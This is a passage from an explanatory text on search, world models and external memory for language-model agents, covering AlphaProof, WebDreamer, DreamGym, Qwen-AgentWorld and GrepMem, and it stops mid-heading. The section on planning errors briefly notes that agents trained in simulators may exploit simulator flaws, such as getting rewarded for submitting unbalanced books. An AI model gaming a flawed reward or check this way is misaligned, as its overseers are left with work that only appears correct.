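DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style loop early in the development of R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. The team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers using a pretrained value model, trained both the policy and the value model on the results, and repeated the process.

The first problem was the size of the tree. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add to each node, but the search then tended to settle on the best of a poor selection. The second problem was the value model. It guides every step, so its mistakes directly affect the solutions, and DeepSeek found it very hard to train one that could distinguish finely between partial solutions. AlphaGo kept getting stronger as its value function improved, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this.

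One reason is probably that unfinished reasoning is harder to score than a Go position, which contains everything that matters for the rest of the game. A half-written solution may contain an error that the next line corrects, or it may look elegant but depend on an early mistake.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no measurements for these attempts and says their failure does not show that the approach can't work. It also reports that search can improve answers when a pretrained value model guides it, but the repeated self-improvement failed. *DeepSearch* (2025) later returned to the idea, building a tree search into training on checkable answers. It chooses the next node to expand from all the open ends of the tree, whereas AlphaZero starts every simulation at the root.

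### AlphaProof's search for proofs

AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero among systems built on language models. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

People usually write Lean proofs using commands called tactics. Lean displays the current hypotheses and remaining goals, the person enters a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or displays the updated hypotheses and goals. AlphaProof treats this display as the state and the text of a tactic as the action. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so the shortest proof has the highest return.

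A network with 3 billion parameters reads the state, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search uses nearly the same rule as AlphaZero's, with the value of a move set to

Q = γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the estimated number of tactics remaining and γ is a discount. If γ were 0.9, a goal one tactic from completion would score 1, a goal five tactics away 0.66 and a goal twenty away 0.14.

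Hubert and colleagues changed the search in three main ways to suit mathematics.

- **More options where they matter.** Nobody can list all possible tactics, so the search samples some from the network. If it keeps returning to a node, it samples more there. This eases the problem of a fixed sample that limited earlier searches.
- **Goals that split.** To prove that P and Q are both true, the search has to prove each one. It works first on the part that looks harder, and gives the whole goal the value of that part.
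- **No commitment to a move.** AlphaZero has to play a move and then search again. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

### A supply of problems

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written proofs. In this respect AlphaProof is more like AlphaGo, which began with human games, than AlphaZero.

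The main training then followed AlphaZero's loop, but mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem, so the team had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways. This produced about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof practiced by trying to prove some statements and disprove others, including the mistranslated ones.

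A scheduling program favoured statements that AlphaProof had not yet tried or had solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. As training went on, it needed much less search. The final version solved roughly 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, which earlier versions could not do even with far more.

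### Training at test time and the 2024 Olympiad

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it receives the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and statements that might be useful steps. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the same reinforcement learning loop on the variants and the original until it proves the original. The mathematician George Pólya similarly advised students to solve an easier related problem first.

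Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Computing times are averages per problem on Google's specialised chips.

| Method | Chip time per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
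| Training at test time | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training at test time | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Giving the search 360 times as much computation raised the score by about 11 percentage points. Training on variants solved many problems that the longer search had missed, but few users have the computing power it requires.

For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of those. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. It then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after two to three days of training on each. These included the sixth problem, the hardest of the competition, which only five human contestants had solved.

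AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it that July as the first AI result at silver-medal level.

### What the exact checker provides

AlphaProof still relies on a learned value function, the part that failed for DeepSeek, but in Lean a bad estimate only wastes time. If a learned judge decides whether a solution is correct, a longer search has more chances to find a wrong solution that the judge accepts. AlphaProof can search for days without that risk because Lean's kernel rejects every false proof.

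Lean also runs each tactic as soon as the network proposes it. The search can discard tactics that don't work, merge those that lead to the same state, and return to any earlier state without side effects. Unlike training on contest questions, training with Lean doesn't require known answers, because Lean can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. This is why 80 million machine-written problems were useful.

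The checker can't verify that the Lean statement means what its author intended. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translation system's first attempt was correct only 60% of the time. A small firm that wants to migrate its accounts has a harder version of this problem, because nobody has formally stated what a correct migration is.

### Planning outside and inside the model

AlphaProof's search is a separate program that calls the network. A language model could instead carry out the search itself by writing it out. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) compared the two approaches in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess and three other games. It could list the legal moves, estimate each move's chance of winning and write out the next position, so the search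 didn't need a separate chess program.

In the external version, an AlphaZero-style search called the model once for each position it examined. The model's chess rating was about 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. (The ratings come from games against Stockfish at various strengths, and the model with search would be too slow for the fast games on which that scale is based.)

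For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to produce search trees written out as text. In a single reply, the model listed promising moves, followed each for a move or two, compared the results and chose one. It wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the researchers asked for larger trees. In one position it first preferred a move that did not win, then looked one move further along its three best options and found the only winning move, a capture.

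In both versions, the model learned to judge chess positions from Stockfish, a separate chess engine that had scored the positions in the training data, including those in the written trees. The study therefore shows that a language model can play better with search than without it, but not that it can teach itself to evaluate positions. According to the paper, how to build a good value function for general conversation remains an open question.

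### Reasoning as a search without a tree

Reasoning models search in a similar way, but in ordinary prose. A model working on 4, 9, 10 and 13 might write that 4 + 10 makes 14, find no way to reach 24 from 9, 13 and 14, and go back to try 10 − 4. The text records the branches already tried. The model can go back in one sentence, and no programmer has to define a step or limit the number of branches. The model's remarks about whether an approach looks promising play the same role as the value function.

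Nobody needs to score these remarks during training, because a reward for the final answer will reinforce abandoning bad approaches early if doing so leads to more correct answers. AlphaZero follows a search rule that its programmers fixed, but training can change how a reasoning model searches. *DeepSeek-R1* describes its training as a way to encourage "in-context search abilities". It also notes that R1 uses fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a search with a fixed number of simulations would not adjust to difficulty.

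Part of the benefit comes from attempts that build on one another. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems in one attempt, and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that only to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single long chain of reasoning. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of searching within a written chain of reasoning.

A model that searches within a single chain of reasoning can still get stuck on a wrong idea. Given 64 attempts at each AIME problem, R1 solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, so some of its failures came from chains that went wrong and never recovered. Separate attempts or a tree search can therefore complement long reasoning.

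Results from the 2025 Olympiad suggest that both approaches work. *Population-Evolve* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI reasoning model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and that former medallists graded its work. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines tree search in Lean with informal reasoning, also reached gold-medal level.

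### Where the improvement comes from

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has argued that anyone who proposes an AlphaZero for language should first explain where the improvement would come from. In his view, AlphaZero improves by exploring the game tree. The rules of Go determine everything about the game, so each position the search reaches is new data, and more computation produces more data. MuZero explores a learned model instead, but it can correct that model by playing real games.

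A language model that judges its own answers has no such source. It can think at length, pick the answer it rates highest and be trained to give that answer immediately. This makes its existing knowledge quicker to use but adds no new knowledge about the world.

The usual reply is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A model might write a sound proof only once in ten attempts and still be able to pick it out. Training on the chosen proofs would then improve the model. These gains must end eventually, but not necessarily soon.

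Branwen accepts that the gains are real and says they help explain why language models work so well. But he observes that in practice they have stopped after two or three rounds. Once a model has learned to write only answers it rates as good, its ratings can no longer separate the better ones from the worse.

For example, suppose that 10 of a model's 100 answers are right, 18 are wrong but the model rates them as right, and 72 are wrong and the model rejects them. Selecting the answers that the model rates as right leaves 28, of which about 36% are right, whereas an exact checker would keep only the 10 right ones. If the model then learns to produce that mixture of 28, a second round of selection changes nothing, because every answer passes.

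The evidence on self-judgement mostly supports Branwen. In the Game of 24 experiments by Feng and colleagues, the untrained judge made the results worse. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) found that larger models are better at generating steps but not at telling good steps from bad ones, so we can't assume, in reply to Branwen, that a larger model will be a better judge.

Branwen had named theorem proving as a likely exception, so results with external checks don't contradict him, but they show that the exception is larger than he suggested when he called such fields "highly abstract niches". R1-Zero kept improving over 10,400 training steps on problems with known answers, though each step was much smaller than the rounds he had in mind. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that by April 2026 two Lean systems had solved all 12 problems of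 the 2025 Putnam competition, and that Aristotle and another system, AxiomProver, had written Lean proofs that settle open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Tests provide a similar check in programming.

Checking the final answer still provides little new information, because it shows only which of the model's own attempts were right. This fits the finding that training on such checks mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. AlphaProof gets more from its checker because its search can assemble proofs that the network would almost never write in a single attempt.

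Outside mathematics and code, Branwen thinks a model would have to choose which new facts to seek. He suggests that it build a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain claim that would change the most conclusions, and ask a person or run an experiment to settle it. An agent that uses tools already gets some new facts, because a command's output or a web page may contain information that its weights don't. If an agent converts a firm's accounts and the totals disagree, it has learned something it couldn't have worked out by thinking. But it learns this only after acting. To choose between two ways of converting the records before trying either, it has to predict what each would do.

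## Predicting what an action will do

An agent working on a website or in a company's accounts can't plan as AlphaZero does, because it has no exact rules for simulating its actions and can't undo many of them. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of Amazon, where an agent can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings.

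An agent can use tree search on a private copy of a website. To return to an earlier page, it resets the copy and repeats every action that led there. In tests by Gu and colleagues, tree search took about ten times as long as acting without search. An agent can't reset someone else's live website, so it can't go back this way.

MuZero suggests learning a world model and searching inside that instead. For a language agent, the world model can work in text. It takes the history and a proposed action, then predicts what the agent would see next, such as the output of a command or a description of the next web page. The agent can use these predictions to compare actions before choosing one, or to practise in the simulated environment during training.

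### Simulating actions before choosing one

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model as both agent and world model. They tested the method, called RAP, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. They used one prompt to have the model rate moves, such as picking up the orange block, and another to have it describe how the blocks would stand afterwards. A tree search explores these imagined states, favouring moves that the model rates as likely and states that meet more of the goal's conditions.

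The baseline was the same model, LLaMA-33B, writing a plan directly after seeing four worked examples. It solved 17% of the two-step problems, 2% of the four-step problems and none of the six-step ones. With 20 rounds of search, RAP solved 100%, 88% and 42%. But Blocksworld is unusually easy to predict, and RAP's search received a list of legal moves in each state.

WebDreamer, the system built by Gu and colleagues, applies the idea to websites:

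1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, it describes what would change on the page.
3. It scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

For example, an agent shopping for a disk might compare clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the world model. VisualWebArena uses private copies of websites, and the other two tests use live ones.

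| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without simulation | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task on VisualWebArena, while tree search took 12 to 16. The gains on the live sites were 11 tasks out of 100 and 5 out of 104. The simulation seems to matter, because scoring the proposed actions without first simulating their results gave only a small improvement.

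Accurate predictions don't help an agent that uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to try actions in. The tasks included Sokoban and controlling a simulated robot arm. On average, most models did worse with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some models rarely used the copy, and others misread the results. WebDreamer avoids part of this problem because a fixed procedure decides when to simulate and how to compare the results.

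### Practising in an imagined environment

A world model can also replace the real environment during reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a system, DreamGym, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on recorded steps from real environments, each with an explanation of why the action led to the next state. During practice, the agent chooses an action. The Llama model then looks up similar past steps, reasons about the action's consequences, writes the next state and decides whether the agent has completed the task. If the agent completes a task only some of the time, the model also writes new variations of that task.

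The researchers compared DreamGym with ordinary GRPO training in the real environments. These are the success rates for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

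The figure of zero excludes the recorded steps used to train the simulator. On WebArena-Lite, a set of realistic web tasks, the paper's text reports success rates above 30%, but its table shows 9% to 15% for DreamGym agents. Still, practice in the simulator worked nearly as well as real practice on the two easier tests, and a little real experience afterwards put the agent well ahead.

The strongest successor from 2026 is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a pair of world models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. They cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. In one experiment, an agent practised on 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, a platform for personal assistants. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. Practice in a simulator without the world-model training raised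 the first score only to 66.7 and left the second unchanged.

Results depended heavily on the instructions researchers gave the simulator. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work across 32 applications, practice in a simulator without detailed instructions lowered the agent's success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. Zuo and colleagues then used records of successful real sessions to specify what the hidden databases contained, and told the simulator to inject errors and incomplete results. The success rate rose to 36.1%. Evidently, someone has to supply a company's records because a world model can't invent them.

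For web research, the simulator generated fictional worlds so that the agent couldn't answer from memory or mistake made-up facts for real ones. On WideSearch, a benchmark where agents fill in tables with information from the web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after 60 steps of training with the simulator, compared with 45.6 after 60 steps with a live search engine. The simulator worked better partly because its search results were less realistic. They left out full answers, so the agent learned to open the pages.

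Learning to predict also improved the agent. Zuo and colleagues trained a model only to predict what an environment would do next, then tested it as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and it improved on six other benchmarks. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. The original model kept changing how the server routed mail and ran out of time. The trained model predicted that the server would check the recipient before the routing, and fixed the list of recipients instead. The researchers did not compare this training with an equal amount of other reinforcement learning, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

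### Programs, where a computer can check the prediction

A prediction of what a program will do is easier to check than a description of a web page, because a computer can run the program. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), is a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned from records of program runs. Meta traced more than 120 million Python functions, recording the local variables as each line ran. If x is 3 and the next line is y = x + 1, the model has to predict that y becomes 4.

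On held-out functions and a standard test called CruxEval, the model predicted the complete set of variables correctly at 96% to 97% of steps. It got the final output right for 94% of the held-out functions and 88% of those in CruxEval.

It is less clear whether this skill makes a model a better agent. In a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding the program traces raised CruxEval accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software bugs fixed went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of agents working on software raised the share of bugs fixed to 22.1%. Perhaps knowing what a command will do to a project matters more for an agent than knowing the value of each variable, which would also explain why the Qwen training helped.

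Newer models still have difficulty predicting long program runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked models to predict what programs would do in 400 test cases, without running any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning, predicted the final output correctly in 93% of cases with short runs and 77% of cases with longer runs. It predicted the correct variable values at a chosen point in the longer runs about 65% of the time. The longer runs also differed in other ways, such as the size of the numbers, so length may not explain the whole drop.

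### How forecast errors add up

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a 50-step forecast is right throughout is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so almost two forecasts in three contain a mistake. A five-step forecast is right about 90% of the time. For a 50-step forecast to be that reliable, the model would need to be 99.8% accurate at each step.

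An agent can see a mistake and repair it, but in a forecast the later steps build on the mistake. But many mistakes don't matter. A wrong price for an item nobody wants to buy won't change which action is best, and MuZero's model is designed to leave out such details.

Some errors come from mispredicting the next action rather than its result. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave Meta's model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because it miscopied the next line of the program and then worked out the result of the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles, or about 99.9% accurate per shuffle.

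WebDreamer had a similar problem. It worked best when it looked one step ahead, and the benefit shrank at two and three steps. The language model tended to imagine helpful follow-up actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option began to look fairly good.

WebDreamer therefore looks one step ahead, acts, and then predicts again from the real page. A wrong prediction can still cause a bad action, but the error doesn't carry over into the next prediction. But a short prediction can miss a delayed problem. An agent moving a firm's accounts might choose a date format that works today but breaks the tax report at the end of the year. The score for each predicted result has to account for everything that happens after the prediction ends, which brings back the difficulty of judging unfinished work.

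### How planning seeks out the model's mistakes

A planner picks the option with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick options that the model overrates. Prediction errors therefore do more damage in planning than one would expect from their average rate.

For example, suppose only one of 10 possible plans works, and the model wrongly predicts whether a plan will work 2% of the time. A planner that picks at random among the plans predicted to succeed will choose the working one about 90% of the time. If it considers 100 plans and still only one works, its success rate falls to about 43%, because roughly two bad plans are also predicted to succeed. The wider search creates more chances for error even though the model is just as accurate. This may help explain why very long searches made MuZero worse at Breakout in the experiments by Guei and colleagues.

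Training inside a world model carries the same risk. If a simulated accounting program accepts books that don't balance, an agent that submits such books by accident gets a reward, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Zuo and colleagues raise the possibility that their agents exploited flaws in the simulator, but point out that the agents also improved in real environments. That shows the training was useful overall, but an agent could still have picked up some bad habits.

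Short forecasts help here too, because errors have fewer steps in which to build up. Staying close to familiar actions, as MuZero does with its priors, also helps.

Training on new real data can remove the model's errors. When an agent carries out a plan that the model overrated, it observes the actual result, and training on that result corrects the model where the planner was exploiting it. MuZero does this continually by playing real games. DreamGym's final 5,000 real steps correct the agent but not the simulator, and the new experience it stores during simulated practice is the simulator's output. For actions that can't be undone, someone first has to provide a safe copy of the environment where the agent can try them.

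A language model can also write the world model as a program. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, developers can test such a program against recorded interactions and ask the language model to repair it where its predictions don't match them. Running the program also avoids calling a slow language model at every simulated step. This approach works best where the rules are compact enough to write down.

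### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks systems should not plan by predicting text. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

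His case starts from the fact that much of the future is unpredictable in detail. Nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model that has to predict every leaf wastes effort on noise. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), instead turns an observation x into an abstract representation E(x). A predictor P then learns to make

P(E(x), a) ≈ E(x′)

where a is an action and x′ is what the system observes afterwards. The representation can leave out whatever is unpredictable. (Training needs a safeguard, because a representation that was the same for everything would be perfectly predictable and useless.) To plan, the system looks for actions whose predicted representation comes close to that of the goal. MuZero's success with hidden states that needn't reproduce the screen supports this approach. LeCun also argues that intelligence begins with action,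 not words, and a lot of what people know about handling objects has never been written down.

The usual reply is that language models have already learned a good deal about what actions do. GPT-4o improved WebDreamer's choices without special training as a simulator. Zuo and colleagues scored predicted responses from 0 to 100, and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 got 58.3, close to the 58.7 of their best specialised model. They also cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof doesn't show that an agent can use that model to plan, and scores below 60 mean the predictions are still far from fully accurate.

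Words can also serve as abstract representations. For example, WebDreamer predicts that a page will show dosage information without predicting every pixel or line of code. This reply to LeCun's argument is fairly convincing for websites, programs and accounts, where most results arrive as text. LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His argument is stronger for robots and other physical systems. *LaLa-World* (2026) combines the two approaches by predicting abstract representations but receiving actions as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to move a robot's gripper.

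LeCun also complains that language models have no lasting memory of their interactions. A world model could predict that an export will leave out the refunds, but an agent wouldn't need that prediction if it had a memory of last month's export.

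## Remembering past episodes outside the weights

An agent can remember a past task, such as last month's export, only if there is a record of it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and its context window empties when a conversation ends. Developers therefore usually keep the record outside the network, as text that the agent can read later. Storing text is easy, but deciding what to write, finding it again at the right moment and getting the agent to act on it are harder. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train these skills.

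### What counts as episodic memory

The term "episodic memory" comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished it from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Episodic memory holds events from a person's own life and how those events relate in time and place, while semantic memory holds organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. A bookkeeper uses semantic memory to know that refunds sit in a separate table, and episodic memory to recall that the March export left them out and that she found the gap two days later.

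Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language agents need episodic memory, and they set out five requirements for it. The memory must last for any length of time, the agent must be able to reason explicitly about its contents, and one occurrence must be enough to create it. It must also preserve the particular event and its context, such as when and why it happened. The table simplifies their assessment of the places where a language agent can keep information.

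| Requirement | Weights | Context window | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts indefinitely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open to explicit reasoning | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from one occurrence | Rarely | Yes | Unclear |
| Preserves the particular event | Depends on the method | Yes | Unclear |
| Preserves its context | No | Yes | Partly at best |

The context window does everything needed to remember past episodes, but it doesn't last. Pink and colleagues argue that longer windows won't solve the problem, because a developer would have to know in advance how far back the agent will ever need to look, and because very long windows are either too expensive or rely on compression that loses details. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of agents for long tasks that a long window also doesn't help if it starts empty every session.

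### Looking up what worked before

Reinforcement learning had its own versions of episodic memory before language agents existed. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built a game-playing agent around a table of past results. For each state s and action a, the table holds the highest return that the agent has ever obtained after taking that action there. At the end of an episode with return R, the agent updates the entry:

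Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), R )

In a familiar state, the agent takes the action with the highest entry. In a new one, it averages the entries of the most similar states it has seen (11 in the Atari experiments). A single good episode can therefore change its behaviour immediately, whereas a neural network's weights shift only slightly with each update.

On five Atari games, this agent initially learned faster than the standard methods, though some of them eventually overtook it on two games. Atari suits a lookup table because the games are deterministic, and 10% to 60% of situations recurred exactly. But the agent also learned quickly in a simple 3D maze where fewer than 0.1% of situations recurred exactly, so it could also use experience from similar situations.

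The table's weakness is that its entries never go down. Suppose one action earns 10 points once in ten tries and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 5. The table records 10 for the first action and 5 for the second, so the agent keeps choosing the first, even though it averages only 1 point.

In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) replaced the maximum with an estimate that can fall as well as rise, and trained a network to identify similar states. The agent stores up to 500,000 memories for each action and averages the 50 nearest, giving closer ones more weight. The table compares its median score across 57 Atari games with those of two versions of DQN, on the same scale as MuZero's scores (100% is human level). Prioritised replay means training more often on the most informative experiences.

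| Playing time | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | −0.7% | −2.4% | 16.7% |
| About 46 hours | 15.7% | 22.4% | 54.6% |
| 185 hours | 52.7% | 89.0% | 83.3% |

Memory helped most when experience was scarce, as it usually is for an agent doing real work. Pritzel and colleagues had their agent store everything, because learning what to store can take a long time. Once the store was full, the agent overwrote the least useful memories.

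### Agent57's memory of where it has been

A memory of good results doesn't help an agent that has never had one, like MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, uses memory to get past this obstacle. It keeps a record of the states it has visited in the current episode and receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar ones:

bonus = 1 / ( √(ΣK) + c )

K measures how similar the current state is to an earlier one, from nearly 0 for a very different state to 1 for an identical one. The sum covers the most similar states in memory, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. Without c, the bonus would be 1 if the memory held one identical state and 0.5 if it held four. The agent therefore earns more by moving to new states than by staying where it is. The formula comes from *Never Give Up* (2020), which describes Agent57's predecessor. A second factor, between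 1 and 5, raises the bonus for states that are rare across all of training.

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report that their agent beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, while MuZero had beaten it on 51. Memory was only part of the reason, since the agent's predecessor had the same memory but did badly on several games that other agents played well. Agent57 added a controller that learns, for each game, how much to explore and how far ahead to value rewards. It also learned separate value functions for the game's score and the exploration bonus.

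Agent57's memory meets few of the requirements that Pink and colleagues set. It starts empty in each episode, as *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) notes. It affects behaviour only through the bonus, so the agent never looks anything up in it to choose a move.

### What each kind of memory loses

A language agent's memory works in a cycle. The agent records information, keeps it in a store, retrieves it when it seems relevant, and uses it to choose an action. If any of these steps fails, the agent can repeat an earlier mistake.

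The simplest option is to keep the whole history in the context window, but this increases the compute needed for each later step and works only until the window is full. Most agents for long tasks therefore shorten the history or store it outside the window.

| Kind of memory | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full history, up to a limit | Everything once the window is full, and sometimes the model's attention before that |
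| Masking | The agent's reasoning and actions | Old results from tools |
| Summaries | The main points so far | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Editable notes | Whatever the agent chose to record | Whatever it left out or overwrote |
| Searchable full log | Every message and result | Nothing, but the agent has to find it |

Summaries and notes are hard to write well because the agent must decide what matters before it knows what it will need. For example, a sensible summary of an export would say that 4,212 records were converted without errors. It would probably omit the number of one odd invoice, even if that invoice explains a mismatch in the totals that the agent finds three hours later.

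### A plain log and a text search

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) compared these options under the same conditions. The paper's own system, GrepMem, lets the agent summarise its work when the context window fills up, but also copies every message and tool result into a plain text file. After the first summary, the agent can search this file with a version of grep, a standard command that finds lines matching a pattern. The system has no index, database or second model to organise the memories.

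The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, under five memory schemes. Each version had a window of 32,768 tokens, the same tools and the same GRPO training on 4,000 episodes, most of them research questions. They then tested the models on four kinds of task, among others:

- Research sessions with three hard questions to answer together.
- Records of other agents' work, which the model reads in pieces before seeing any questions.
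- Exact values from ContextBench, a test in which the model reads up to 968,000 tokens of records and then answers 24 questions.
- Service logs, also from ContextBench, where the model has to find particular entries or count those that meet a condition.

| Memory scheme | Research | Agent records | Exact values | Service logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, stop when full | 0.2% | 26.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
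| Hide old tool results | 34.8% | 44.9% | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| Summaries | 38.1% | 45.2% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Notes and searchable history (MemGPT) | 39.9% | 45.4% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Summaries and full log (GrepMem) | 46.9% | 46.1% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

GrepMem scored 95% to 97% on ContextBench, while the two schemes that discard information scored at most 21%. That gap is largely expected, since no summary can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens of arbitrary values. The comparison with MemGPT is more informative because MemGPT also kept a searchable history, alongside a notepad and an archive. MemGPT was slightly better at finding exact values, but it was much worse on the service logs and used more than three times as many tokens on ContextBench. GrepMem's search tool can count matching lines, which probably explains part of its lead on the service logs, a test that involves counting.

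On the agent records, the four schemes that could continue past a full window scored within 1.2 percentage points of one another. Many of the questions were about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. GrepMem scored slightly higher than summaries on these records but used 2.3 times as many tokens.

The result on research sessions is weaker than it looks. GrepMem beat summaries by 8.8 points after training, but training had lowered the summary scheme's score from 45.2% to 38.1%. The trained GrepMem agent was only 1.7 points better than the untrained agent with summaries. With 828 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also trained each scheme only once, so the summary scheme might not get worse in a second run.

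Reinforcement learning helped GrepMem most on the service logs, where it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 95.3%. Part of this gain may come from training on material similar to the test, because 15% of the training episodes were artificial streams in the style of ContextBench. On exact values, the untrained model already scored 93.9%, so most of the benefit there came from having the log.

Many memory systems use a language model to extract facts from the history, link related notes or build a graph of who did what. These results suggest adopting such a system only if it outperforms a text file. An extracted fact is a kind of summary, so it can omit details needed to answer a later question.

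Text search matches words rather than meanings, so an agent that searches for "refund" finds nothing if the old log uses "credit note". A graph or a search by meaning might connect the two. A complete log also keeps passwords and personal data that a summary might have dropped. GrepMem's log covered a single episode, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work over months of different jobs, when a common word might match thousands of lines.

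### Training an agent to manage its memory

A language model writes a note by producing tokens, like any other text, so reinforcement learning can treat memory operations as actions and reward them when the task succeeds.

Two systems from 2025 showed that reinforcement learning can train language models to manage a memory outside their weights. *Memory-R1* describes one agent that manages a store of memories and another that answers questions from them, both trained with a reward for answers that exactly match the correct one. Training needed only 152 examples, and the skills carried over to two other tests of conversational memory. MemAgent reads a long document in pieces, rewrites a short memory after each one, and receives a reward based only on its final answer.

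Credit assignment is hard in long tasks, and especially hard for memory when the reward is for the final answer. An agent may write a note at step 10 that has no effect until step 200. If the task succeeds, that note gets the same credit as every useless note in the episode. *InfoMem* (2026) adds a bonus for correct attempts whose memory carries more information about the known answer. This separates attempts with good memories from those that succeeded despite poor ones. But each attempt still gets a single score, so the score doesn't show which memory updates helped.

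### Measuring what one rewrite adds

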